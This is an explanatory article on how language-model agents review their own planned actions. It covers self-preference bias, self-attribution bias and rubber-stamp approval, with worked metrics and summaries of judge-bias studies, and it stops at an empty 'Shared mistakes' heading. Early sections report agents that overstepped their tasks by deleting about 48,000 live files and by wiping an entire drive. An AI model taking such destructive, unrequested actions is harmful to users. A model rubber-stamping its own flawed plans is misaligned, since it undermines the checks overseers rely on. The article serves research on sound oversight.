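# Self-preference bias and rubber-stamp approval when language-model agents review their own plans

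## Self-review before an agent acts, and what counts as rubber-stamping

A language model is an AI system, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that produces text in reply to text. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by issuing tool calls and reading their results. A tool call is a structured request for software to do something, such as run a command or send an email. Agents book flights, edit code and manage files, and some of their actions are hard to reverse. Many developers therefore add a review step before the software executes a call, and they often have the model that proposed the call review it. Self-review means that a model judges an output it produced or an action it proposed.

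A model may approve its own proposals too easily for several reasons. It may favour its own text over text by others, judge an action more leniently because the action is presented as its own, or approve nearly everything. Evidence for one of these faults is not evidence for the others, so each needs its own definition and measurement.

### The agent loop

Suppose a developer asks an agent to rebuild the test environment of a data project. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model only emits structured requests; software runs each operation and returns the result to the conversation. The model first requests a list of the project's folders. After the software returns the list, the model requests the deletion of a folder called "old_test_env". The software deletes the folder and reports success. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or stops for some other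 reason.

Nothing happens to the folder until the software executes the request. Before then, the software can hold the request and have a person, a program or a model check it.

On each round, the software sends the model the original messages, the model's earlier replies and the newest tool result. The user's messages and the tool results appear in user turns, and the model's own output appears in assistant turns. A request the model has just made therefore comes back to it in an assistant turn, as something it has already said.

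An agent deleting a folder can also destroy files outside it. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was rebuilding a testing environment. The agent mistook junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere, for ordinary folders. It followed them into the live working files and deleted about 48,000 of those files in under two minutes. It also damaged the project's version history beyond recovery. The OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025) records an earlier case in which an agent turned a request to delete one folder into a command that wiped a whole drive.

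### Where a review fits, and the forms it takes

Many agent loops have no review at all and execute a proposed call as soon as the model produces it, as *Think Before You Act* (2026) notes. The system in that paper adds a pre-action review, meaning a review that takes place after the model proposes an action and before the software executes it. The loop then has four stages:

1. The model proposes a message or a tool call.
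2. A trigger decides whether the proposal needs checking. Calls that change something, such as a booking or a cancellation, do. So do messages that end the attempt, for instance by transferring the customer to a human. Everything else goes straight through.
3. The check passes or flags the proposal.
4. The software executes a passed proposal. It discards a flagged one, and the model tries again with feedback on the problem.

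The trigger exists because an agent can often correct a mistaken answer later in the conversation, while an unauthorised change to a record may be harder to undo. The loop also needs a rule for ending unresolved disagreements. In this system, the model can revise a call that changes something at most twice, after which the software executes the next proposal without a further check. Such a design can execute a call that no reviewer has approved.

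The checker in *Think Before You Act* is a separate model, so the agent is not reviewing itself. Developers who use the same model as both agent and checker rely on the hypothesis that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them, which Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) identify as the basis for the practice in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*

A self-review can sit in three places relative to the proposal.

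A model can propose an action and check it in the same reply. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) includes an instruction for the model to form its initial reasoning and then briefly critique it. Anthropic offers a "think" tool for a similar purpose, which lets the model stop and think after it has begun its response. The suggested instructions for the tool, quoted by The Decoder, include verifying that the planned action complies with all policies. In the folder example, the model would write its plan to delete "old_test_env", add a few lines on whether the deletion is safe, and then either issue the call or change it.

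The review can be a follow-up question. After the model finishes a reply containing the proposed call, the software holds the call and adds a new user message, such as "How risky is this action, from 0 to 10?" The model answers with its own proposal in the assistant turn just above. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) notes that this method appeals to developers because it is simple to build and needs little extra computation, since the software can reuse what it has already computed for the conversation.

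When the review runs in a separate call, the software opens a new conversation and pastes the proposal into a user turn as material to judge, usually with the history that led to it. *No Action Without a NOD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a full set of instructions for such a review. Under these instructions, the model audits a proposed message or tool call before execution. It must check the proposal against the user's instructions and the system's policies, then check every identifier, parameter and calculation against the conversation. It returns a short explanation, a yes-or-no field for approval and, where needed, a correction. This is still a self-review because the same model wrote the proposal, although nothing in the layout marks the proposal as the model's own.

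Commercial products also use separate calls. In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a feature of the coding agent Codex, a second Codex agent handles approvals that would otherwise wait for a person. It receives a compact transcript and the exact request, but not the first agent's hidden reasoning. If it denies the request, the first agent must find a materially safer route or stop and ask the user. Routine actions inside the permitted area never reach the reviewer, so its approval rate covers only requests that cross a boundary.

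These forms can overlap. *From Uncertainty to Action* also describes a critic that works in a copy of the agent's environment and can still see the agent's earlier work. It is told to stop pursuing the task and verify "the work above", and it may read but not change anything.

### Three faults that look alike

In the earlier example, an agent wants to delete "old_test_env". If that folder contains a junction leading to the project's live data, the proposed command would follow the junction into that data. The proposal would then be flawed, and a good reviewer would reject it.

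Self-preference bias means rating one's own output higher than equally good output from others. Detecting it takes at least two outputs. Suppose another model has also written a plan for the clean-up, in different words but with the same oversight about the junction. The reviewer gives its own plan 8 out of 10 and the other plan 5. The plans are equally bad, so quality cannot explain the gap. Equal quality matters because a model that prefers its own plan when that plan is better has made no mistake.

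Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate the same action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own, so it can occur with only one plan. For example, a reviewer might see the deletion command twice with identical text, once in an assistant turn as its own earlier proposal and once pasted into a new conversation with no author given. If it rates the risk at 2 out of 10 in the first layout and 8 in the second, only the presentation can account for the difference, provided that the difference holds up over repeated trials, since a model's ratings vary from run to run. Khullar and colleagues found that placement in the conversation shifts ratings in this way.

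A reviewer is rubber-stamping when it approves flawed proposals about as often as sound ones, with both rates near 100%. This can happen regardless of who wrote the proposals. For example, a reviewer might approve deleting an empty cache folder, which is harmless, and also approve deleting "old_test_env", which has a path into the live data. If it approves nearly every deletion, its approval provides almost no information about whether a deletion is safe.

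Any of these faults can occur without the others. A model with a self-preference bias might rate its own bad plan at 3 and a rival's equally bad plan at 1, but reject both, so neither plan runs. A model that approves every plan, whoever wrote it, rubber-stamps without favouring its own work. A self-attribution bias may lower a risk rating from 9 to 7 without changing the decision, if the software blocks everything above 5. The same shift does damage when it lowers a rating from above 5 to 5 or below.

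Experiments on self-review also differ in where the judged text comes from. A review is on-policy when the reviewer judges text it has just generated, and off-policy when the text comes from another source, such as another model, a person or a stored test set. This distinction is separate from layout, which is how the conversation presents the text. For example, a researcher can insert a command written by a person into an assistant turn, so that it appears to be the model's own. That test is off-policy with a self-attributing layout. A researcher can also put the model's own fresh proposal into a user turn without naming an author, and that test is on-policy. Off-policy tests are convenient because every reviewer can judge the same fixed examples. However, an agent that checks its own next step is working on-policy, and results from one setting may not carry over to the other.

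### Approval rates and error rates

The approval rate is the share of all reviewed proposals that the reviewer accepts. It is the easiest figure to collect because any system that logs its decisions has it. The false-approval rate is the share of flawed proposals that the reviewer accepts, and the false-rejection rate is the share of sound proposals that it rejects. These two rates are more informative, but to calculate them, someone has to establish which proposals were flawed without relying on the reviewer's verdict, using a test suite, a written policy or a careful human reading.

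An invented example shows how far these figures can diverge. An agent proposes 100 tool calls, 90 sound and 10 flawed. A perfect reviewer approves only the 90 sound calls. A lenient reviewer approves those 90 and 9 of the flawed ones, 99 in total. The table adds a reviewer that approves everything and the average results of one that rejects ten calls at random.

| Reviewer | Sound calls approved (of 90) | Flawed calls approved (of 10) | Approval rate | False-approval rate | False-rejection rate |
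|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 90 | 0 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Lenient | 90 | 9 | 99% | 90% | 0% |
| Approves everything | 90 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Rejects ten at random | 81 | 9 | 90% | 90% | 10% |

The perfect reviewer approves 90% of calls and the lenient reviewer approves 99%, but their false-approval rates are 0% and 90%. The lenient reviewer is very close to a rubber stamp. With it, 9 of 99 executed calls are flawed, or about 9%, compared with 10% without review. The random reviewer is useless, even though it has exactly the same approval rate as the perfect one.

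The arithmetic behind this is short. If *p* is the share of proposals that are flawed, then

approval rate = (1 − *p*) × (1 − false-rejection rate) + *p* × false-approval rate.

When *p* is small, the last term hardly matters. If one call in a hundred is flawed, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of calls, and a reviewer that approves everything approves 100%. A high approval rate alone therefore does not show rubber-stamping, because most of the proposals may have been fine.

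A high approval rate is not enough to show that human reviewers are rubber-stamping, either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though it allows that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Anthropic may well be right, but a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if the other 3% were dangerous.

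The false-approval rate also has weaknesses. A reviewer that rejects everything has a rate of 0%, so the rate means little without the false-rejection rate. It is also calculated only from the flawed cases, which may be few. The invented example has ten flawed calls, so a single call changes the rate by ten percentage points. If those ten are a random sample, 9 approvals are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

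When reviewers give a score instead of a verdict, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a reviewer scores a random sound item above a random flawed one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a reviewer rates the safety of two sound deletions at 9 and 6, and of two flawed ones at 7 and 2. The sound deletion scores higher in three of the four possible sound-flawed pairs, all except 6 against 7, so the AUROC is 0.75.

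AUROC measures how well a reviewer ranks sound calls above flawed ones, regardless of the approval threshold. A reviewer that gives every sound call a 9 and every flawed call a 7 has an AUROC of 1.0. If the software approves anything above 5, that reviewer still lets every flawed call through, but raising the threshold to 8 blocks them all and still approves the sound ones. A reviewer that gives every call a 9 produces the same approvals at the lower threshold, but its AUROC is 0.5, and no threshold can make it separate sound calls from flawed ones.

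## Measuring whether a model favours its own output

Most research on self-preference concerns judge models, which are language models that score or compare outputs. In a typical test, the judge sees a question and two anonymous answers, one of which it wrote earlier, and picks the one it considers better. A judge that usually picks its own answer is not necessarily biased, since its answers may be better.

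In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers to every question. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4% of comparisons, while Qwen 3.8 27B did so in 18.8%. Much of this gap comes from differences in the answers rather than in bias, because the eight judges together also ranked Opus's answers first and those of Qwen 3.8 27B last. Both models still ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did.

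A measure of self-preference therefore needs an estimate of quality that does not come from the judge.

### Tasks with a checkable answer

An answer key is the simplest such estimate. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short Python programs that were run against test cases (MBPP+). The 11 judges came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families and had between 3 billion (3B) and 72 billion (72B) parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents. Because the order of two answers can sway a judge, each judge saw every pair in both orders, and opposite verdicts counted as a tie.

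The study's two main measures use only the questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct:

legitimate self-preference ratio = votes for its own correct answers ÷ all votes for its own answers

harmful self-preference propensity = votes for its own wrong answers ÷ all questions where its own answer was wrong

For Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, the first figure was 96.57% and the second was 86%. Both can be high because the first is a share of the judge's votes for itself, while the second is a share of the questions it got wrong. Suppose a judge is right on 95 of 100 such questions, and votes for itself on 94 of those 95 and on 4 of the 5 it got wrong. Then 94 of its 98 votes for itself are correct, which is 96%, but it still votes for itself on 80% of the questions it got wrong.

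Models that did better on a task also judged answers to it more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across the three tasks. But on MATH500 and MMLU, the better models were also more likely to favour their own answer when it was wrong. Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own answer on 73% of the MMLU questions it got wrong.

The harmful propensity is the more relevant figure for an agent that reviews its own plans, because the review is meant to catch errors. It resembles the false-approval rate, except that these judges were shown a correct alternative, which a plan reviewer usually doesn't have.

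A high propensity does not prove favouritism, however. A judge that cannot tell good answers from bad ones and decides by coin toss will back its own wrong answers half the time, but it will back everyone else's just as often.

### Gold judgments and the DBG score

Many tasks have no answer key. For these, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used a "gold judgment", the average of votes from three other models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judges give those answers.

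The reasoning behind the score starts from a simple model. Suppose a judge's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus a bias *b* if the judge wrote it. Let δ be the quality gap between the judge's answer and its opponent's. The judge then prefers its own answer with probability σ(δ + *b*), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would prefer it with probability σ(δ). So

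DBG score = average over all questions of σ(δ + *b*) − σ(δ).

The score is zero when *b* is zero, however good the judge's answers are. It also depends on how close the two answers are in quality. A bias of 0.4 adds about 10 percentage points to the win rate when the answers are equally good, but only 1.5 points when δ is 3, because the judge's answer would nearly always win without the bias.

On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B. The gold judges gave Qwen 54.5%, so its DBG score was −2.2 points and, if anything, Qwen underrated itself. With Llama as the judge, Qwen's win rate was 50.0%, so without the gold judgments Qwen would have looked slightly biased towards its own answers.

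Smaller models had far worse DBG scores. When Chen, Wang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes with Llama-3.1-70B, the 0.5B model scored 41.7% and the 14B model scored 2.1%. They concluded that developers should use larger models as judges. The better scores of larger models can be consistent with the finding that stronger models back their own errors more often, because the DBG score averages over all questions and stronger models get fewer of them wrong.

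The gold judgments are only moderately reliable. Human annotators compared 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models and gave the larger model a win rate of 63%, close to the gold judges' 66%. On individual pairs, people and gold judges agreed 74% of the time, compared with about 54% expected by chance at those win rates. A DBG score of 2 or 3 points is no larger than the gap between the gold and human win rates.

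### Human ratings and a regression

Human ratings avoid the risk that the gold judges share a bias, but they bring a problem of their own. If a model gives its own answers 9 out of 10 and people give them 7, the model may simply be a lenient marker who gives everyone 2 points too many. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate leniency from self-preference with a regression, a statistical model that splits each rating into parts:

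judge's rating = baseline + judge's leniency + β × human rating + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from another model in the judge's family) + adjustment for the quality being rated + error

Here β measures how closely the judge follows the human ratings, and γ is the self-preference bias, the extra points a judge gives its own answer over another model's answer with the same human rating. In one of the study's simulated examples, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. An answer with a human rating of 0.5 then gets 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did.

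The real data covered 596 prompts and 5,364 answers from nine models. Three trained annotators rated each answer on qualities such as helpfulness and completeness. The same nine models also judged the answers. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also overrated other models from their own family.

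These effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where nearly all average ratings fell between 0.90 and 1.0. That is enough to reorder two closely matched models in a ranking, but it would rarely turn a rejection into an approval.

The estimates stayed much the same when Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for answer length or replaced the human ratings with ratings from unrelated models. The method assumes that, apart from self-preference, judges and people favour the same qualities in an answer. If a judge rates bulleted answers higher than people do, and also writes them, the regression will count the difference as self-preference.

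The direction of the bias varies between models in other work too. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. On one benchmark, the self-ratings ranged from 38% lower for GPT-4o to 90% higher for GLM-4-flash.

### Earned and unearned votes

An answer key, a gold judgment or a human rating can show that a judge backed an inferior answer of its own, but not that it did so *because* the answer was its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most of the measured bias comes from question difficulty. A question that a judge answered badly is probably hard for that judge, so the judge will also assess other answers to it badly. To test this, they re-ran four earlier sets of experiments, including those of both Chen teams, on nine datasets with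 16 models.

Self-preference bias can be measured as SP − Acc. SP is the average probability that a judge votes for its own answer. Acc is the share of questions on which the judge's answer is better than its opponent's, according to an answer key or gold judges.

Now separate the questions the judge won from those it lost. LSP (legitimate self-preference) is the average probability that it votes for itself on the questions it won. ILSP (illegitimate self-preference) is the same average on the questions it lost. Since SP = Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP, subtracting Acc gives

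Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP).

The first term is credit that the judge gave itself without earning it. The second is credit that it earned but withheld.

Suppose a judge's answer is better on 60 of 100 questions, so Acc is 0.6. It votes for its own answer with an average probability of 0.8 on those 60 and 0.5 on the other 40. The unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, the withheld credit is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the bias is the difference, 0.08. Subtracting Acc from SP gives the same result, 0.68 − 0.60 = 0.08.

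The two terms can cancel out. If the same judge had an LSP of two-thirds, its bias would be zero, even though it would still give half its vote to its own answer on every question it lost. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on ILSP.

The formula can also show a bias in weak judges that have no preference. For a judge that picks at random, LSP and ILSP are both 0.5, so the formula reduces to 0.5 − Acc. Its measured bias is then 40 percentage points in its own favour if it wins 10% of questions, and 40 points against itself if it wins 90%.

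### Swapping in another model's losing answer

The remedy is a control group. Take a question on which the judge's answer lost to an opponent's. Find a third model whose answer to that question also lost to the same opponent. The judge votes first between its own answer and the opponent's, and then between the third model's answer and the opponent's. The question is equally hard both times, but in the second vote there is no answer of its own to favour. The excess self-preference is

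probability of voting for its own losing answer − probability of voting for the other model's losing answer.

If several models qualify as substitutes, the calculation uses their average. A judge that chooses at random gets 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A positive excess larger than chance would produce is evidence that authorship affects the judge's choices.

The table gives some contrasting results. The middle column of figures follows from the other two by subtraction.

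| Judge | Task | Vote for own losing answer | Vote for others' losing answers | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH500 | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MBPP+ | 29.6% | 28.6% | +1.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | TruthfulQA | 28.9% | 16.6% | +12.3 |
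| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

On MATH500, Llama-3.2-3B gave almost a third of its vote to its own wrong answers, which earlier methods would count as bias, but it gave slightly more to other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B did favour its own wrong answers, giving them 54% of its vote, although it would have given 34% to any model's wrong answers. This result rests on only 20 cases, compared with 144 for Llama-3.2-3B, because a strong model gets few questions wrong.

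Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the individual results stayed statistically significant. The 10.4% is what remains after an average fall of 89.6%. It does not describe a typical judge, because many of the falls in that average exceed 100%, which happens when the excess is negative. The average fall was 99% on MATH500, 83% on translation, 79% on AlpacaEval and 68% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are truthful. On MMLU, 7 of the 11 judges still had a significant excess, compared with 2 of 11 on MATH500.

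The control also changes which models look worst. The next table covers Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval against Llama-3.1-70B, the same match-up in which DBG scores fell steeply as model size increased.

| Judge | Vote for own losing answer | Vote for others' losing answers | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
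| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |

The 0.5B model, whose DBG score was 41.7%, was effectively choosing at random. The 32B model backed losing answers much less often, but it gave its own losing answers more than twice the vote it gave to others'. The bias that remains after the control is therefore smaller, and it is clearer in some of the larger models and on tasks such as general knowledge, instruction following and truthfulness.

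It matters to a developer which of the two problems a reviewer has. Switching to another model of equal ability should help if the reviewer backs its own errors because it favours its own output, but may not help if it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one on that question. The flawed answer gets through in both cases, and the control does not lower that error rate.

### Objections to the matched answers

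The control becomes less reliable the more the two losing answers differ in quality. Both lost to the same opponent, but one may have been nearly right and the other nonsense. This is a particular worry for open-ended tasks, where a losing answer can still be good. GPT-4's news summaries are a likely example. The substitutes came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, and their losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's, which would hide any favouritism.

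Roytburg and colleagues found that the judges' win rates correlated at 0.85 with those of their substitutes, so the substitutes were on the whole about as capable. Removing substitutes from the judge's own family made little difference. This check was needed because a judge that favours its whole family would also favour those substitutes, which would make the measured excess too small.

They also tried two stricter matches on MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+ combined. One kept only substitutes with the same wrong final answer as the judge. The other kept only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. Most judges stayed near zero under both, although 4 of the 11 changed sign under at least one. The larger models gave a less settled picture:

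- Qwen2.5-72B had an excess of 12.8 points with all substitutes and about 8 points under either strict match.
- Qwen2.5-32B kept its excess of nearly 12 points when the wrong answers were identical, but fell to 3.9 points, with a standard error of 3.9, when the substitutes were the closest models.
- Llama-3.3-70B rose from 4.4 to 13.5 points with identical wrong answers and fell to 2.1 with the closest models.

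In the identical-answer check, the judge agrees equally with both final answers, so any excess preference for its own output must come from the text around the answer, such as the reasoning or style. The size of this excess is less certain, because in the closest-model check it was no longer distinguishable from zero for two of these three models.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) matches answers directly on quality, comparing only those that benchmark judges scored as about equal, and subtracts a baseline that leaves out the judge's own answers. This avoids relying on a shared opponent, but the quality scores still come from models.

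### Confidence and written reasoning

Roytburg and colleagues also measured how undecided the judges were, using Shannon entropy, which for a two-way vote is 1 bit at 50–50 and about 0.47 bits at 90–10. On questions that a judge had lost, its average entropy was much the same whether the pair contained its own answer or a substitute from another model, and the two averages had a correlation of 0.85 across experiments. This fits the view that much of the uncertainty comes from hard questions rather than authorship.

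Entropy is weaker evidence than the swap. A vote of 90% for an answer has the same entropy as a vote of 90% against it, so a judge could strongly favour its own answers and strongly reject all others without changing the entropy.

Their last test examined chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that this lowered the harmful self-preference propensity, and that the propensity was lower still in models built for long reasoning. With the control in place, the effect was inconsistent. On MATH500, reasoning first raised the excess for Qwen2.5-14B from −2.8 to 18.4 points but lowered it for Qwen2.5-32B from 12.4 to 8.3.

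The raw vote and the excess can move in opposite directions, as they did on MMLU. With written reasoning, four of five judges gave more of their vote to their own wrong answers, yet the excess fell for all five. Llama-3.3-70B's vote rose from 65.4% to 68.2% for its own wrong answers and from 42.1% to 58.5% for other models', so it favoured its own answers less but was no better at spotting errors. These comparisons are rough because the runs with and without reasoning list different numbers of cases.

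### Evidence from newer models

All the judges in that study are older than the models now in common use, and two studies of newer models have conflicting results.

Ansari and colleagues held the answer fixed and changed the judge:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

Rank 1 is best, so a positive score means a model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. All eight models had positive scores, with an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score, at 2.94. It ranked its own answers about 1.7 on average, while the outside judges ranked them about 4.7.

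Poor judging could explain some of the lower scores. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average, which is better than a model deserves if its answers belong near the bottom. This may explain Qwen 3.8 27B's score of 0.32. Random ranking cannot explain GPT-5.6 Sol's score, and it would give Claude Opus 5 a negative score instead of the 0.97 it had, because the other models already ranked its answers near the top.

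But the comparison cannot show which judge was right. A model may rank its own answer highly because the same views on treatment shape both the answer and the ranking. The physicians' blinded review could show whether the outside judges ranked the answers more accurately, but it was not complete.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested for self-preference without using the models' own wording. Each of ten models repeatedly picked 20 story elements from a fixed pool of 200 ready-made sentences. All ten then rated every selection on a 7-point scale without knowing its source. Seven gave their own selections higher average ratings. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but most other judges also rated its selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness, the average self-preference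 was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

The contrast with the medical study may mean that self-preference depends on features of written text, such as style, that a list of ready-made sentences lacks. The tasks and several of the models also differ, so the two results do not prove this. The average effect was near zero, but when Chae and colleagues let the effect vary by judge, it varied widely, with a standard deviation of roughly half a point on the 7-point scale. Some judges may therefore have overrated their own selections while others underrated theirs.

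## Why a model might favour its own output

Even under Roytburg and colleagues' matched-answer control, some judges backed their own losing answers more than those of other models. Researchers have proposed three causes. A judge may favour its own text because it recognises it. It may favour predictable wording, and its own wording is usually predictable to it. Or it may repeat the mistake it made when it wrote the answer, and so agree with it. The cause matters because a short tool call offers much less to recognise than a page of prose.

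### Self-recognition

Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own output from text by others. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed it as a cause of self-preference. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. They then showed each model its own summary beside one by another model or a person, with no authors named, and asked in separate prompts which summary was better and which one the model had written.

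GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further to identify a summary's author. After training on summaries of 500 articles, both models identified their own work more than 90% of the time. Their preference for their own summaries rose roughly in line with their ability to recognise them, although the training had only taught them to identify the author.

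This is suggestive, but fine-tuning also made the models more confident in their pairwise choices generally. A model that already leaned slightly towards its own summary on both questions would score higher on both, even if recognition had no effect on preference. Panickssery and colleagues describe their evidence for a causal link as initial.

They also labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary carried their own label. On CNN/DailyMail the swap made no clear difference, and Llama 2 did not respond clearly on either dataset. So telling a judge who wrote a text can sometimes sway it. The swap does not show that a judge works out authorship without labels and then acts on it.

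The original study had no independent measure of which summary was better. When Roytburg and colleagues re-ran it with their control, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own losing summaries a share of the vote 18 to 23 percentage points lower than the share they gave other models' losing summaries. Differences in quality may hide some favouritism in this result, but the data that made self-recognition the leading explanation no longer show self-preference in the unmodified models. Roytburg and colleagues did not address the fine-tuning result in their re-run.

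### Whether models know their own text

Self-recognition can cause a bias only in models that can recognise their own writing. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, whether they had written each of 1,000 texts. Each model had written a tenth of the texts, so a model that always denied authorship would have been right 90% of the time. The models averaged 82% on 100-word texts and 72% on 500-word texts. When they had to choose the author from a list of all ten models, they were right about 10% of the time, which is chance. On the longer texts, they chose a GPT or Claude model 97.7% of the time.

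These results depend on both a model's ability to recognise its own text and its willingness to claim it. GPT-5, for example, reasoned that it should not claim authorship without certainty. A model that nearly always answers "no" might still judge its own texts slightly more likely to be its own than other texts, but a yes-or-no answer would hide this. Asking the model to choose between two texts avoids that problem, but the model may then rely on other cues. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Davidson and colleagues in which models asked to find their own answer picked the one they considered best.

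Length is another such cue. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) found that this small Llama model could tell its own text from that of several other models. When all texts were trimmed to the same length, the model lost most of this ability, though it could still usually tell its own text from human writing.

A model that appears to recognise its own output may only be picking out text it could have written. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B claimed its own one-sentence summaries with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88. It claimed summaries from the base model, which had not been trained as an assistant, with similar probability, and it almost never claimed human-written ones.

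### Familiar wording

A judge could favour its own text without any sense of who wrote it, if it likes predictable wording. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a given model. If the tokens of a text have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

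Suppose a model gives the three words of "Remove unused files" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. If the same model gives the words of "Purge stale files" probabilities of 1/10, 1/20 and 1/5, the perplexity is 10. Both phrases mean the same thing, but "Remove unused files" is more familiar to the model. Since models mostly write tokens to which they assign high probability, their own text tends to have low perplexity for them.

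Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for this effect in 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. They grouped the pairs of answers by difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with people's. Four of the six judges in this analysis favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did, and for those four it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer. On this account, a judge favours text that resembles its own writing, whichever model produced it, and its own output benefits most.

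Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexity values for GPT-4, the most biased of the eight judges they tested, so their perplexity analysis leaves out the clearest case of self-preference. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. One of the four judges that favoured familiar wording, oasst-pythia-12b, slightly underrated its own answers overall, so favouring familiar wording does not always produce self-preference.

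Later tests suggest that familiarity is not the only cause. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared outputs that were about equally familiar to a judge, as measured by perplexity. They used a ratio in which 1 means no self-preference. Among the most familiar quarter of outputs, the ratio was 1.48 on a coding benchmark, which is hard to explain by familiarity alone, but only 1.03 on a medical one. Self-preference was also stronger for outputs that the judge identified as its own. This may be because judges recognise their own work and favour it, but the same pattern would appear if judges simply identified any output they thought was good as their own.

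Familiarity and recognition may also be separate processes in the same model. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models read their own and one another's answers. Each model predicted the next token with more certainty when it read its own text. The researchers traced part of this effect to an internal signal of how surprising the text was.

They then asked Llama-3.1-70B whether someone else had written the start of its answer. They could reverse its judgement by altering its stored representation of the user's question, but the part of that alteration related to surprise had no effect. Ackerman and Panickssery likewise found almost no link between perplexity and their model's claims of authorship. A model might therefore respond to familiar text without being able to identify it as its own, in which case asking "did you write this?" would be a poor test for the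 bias.

### Shared mistakes

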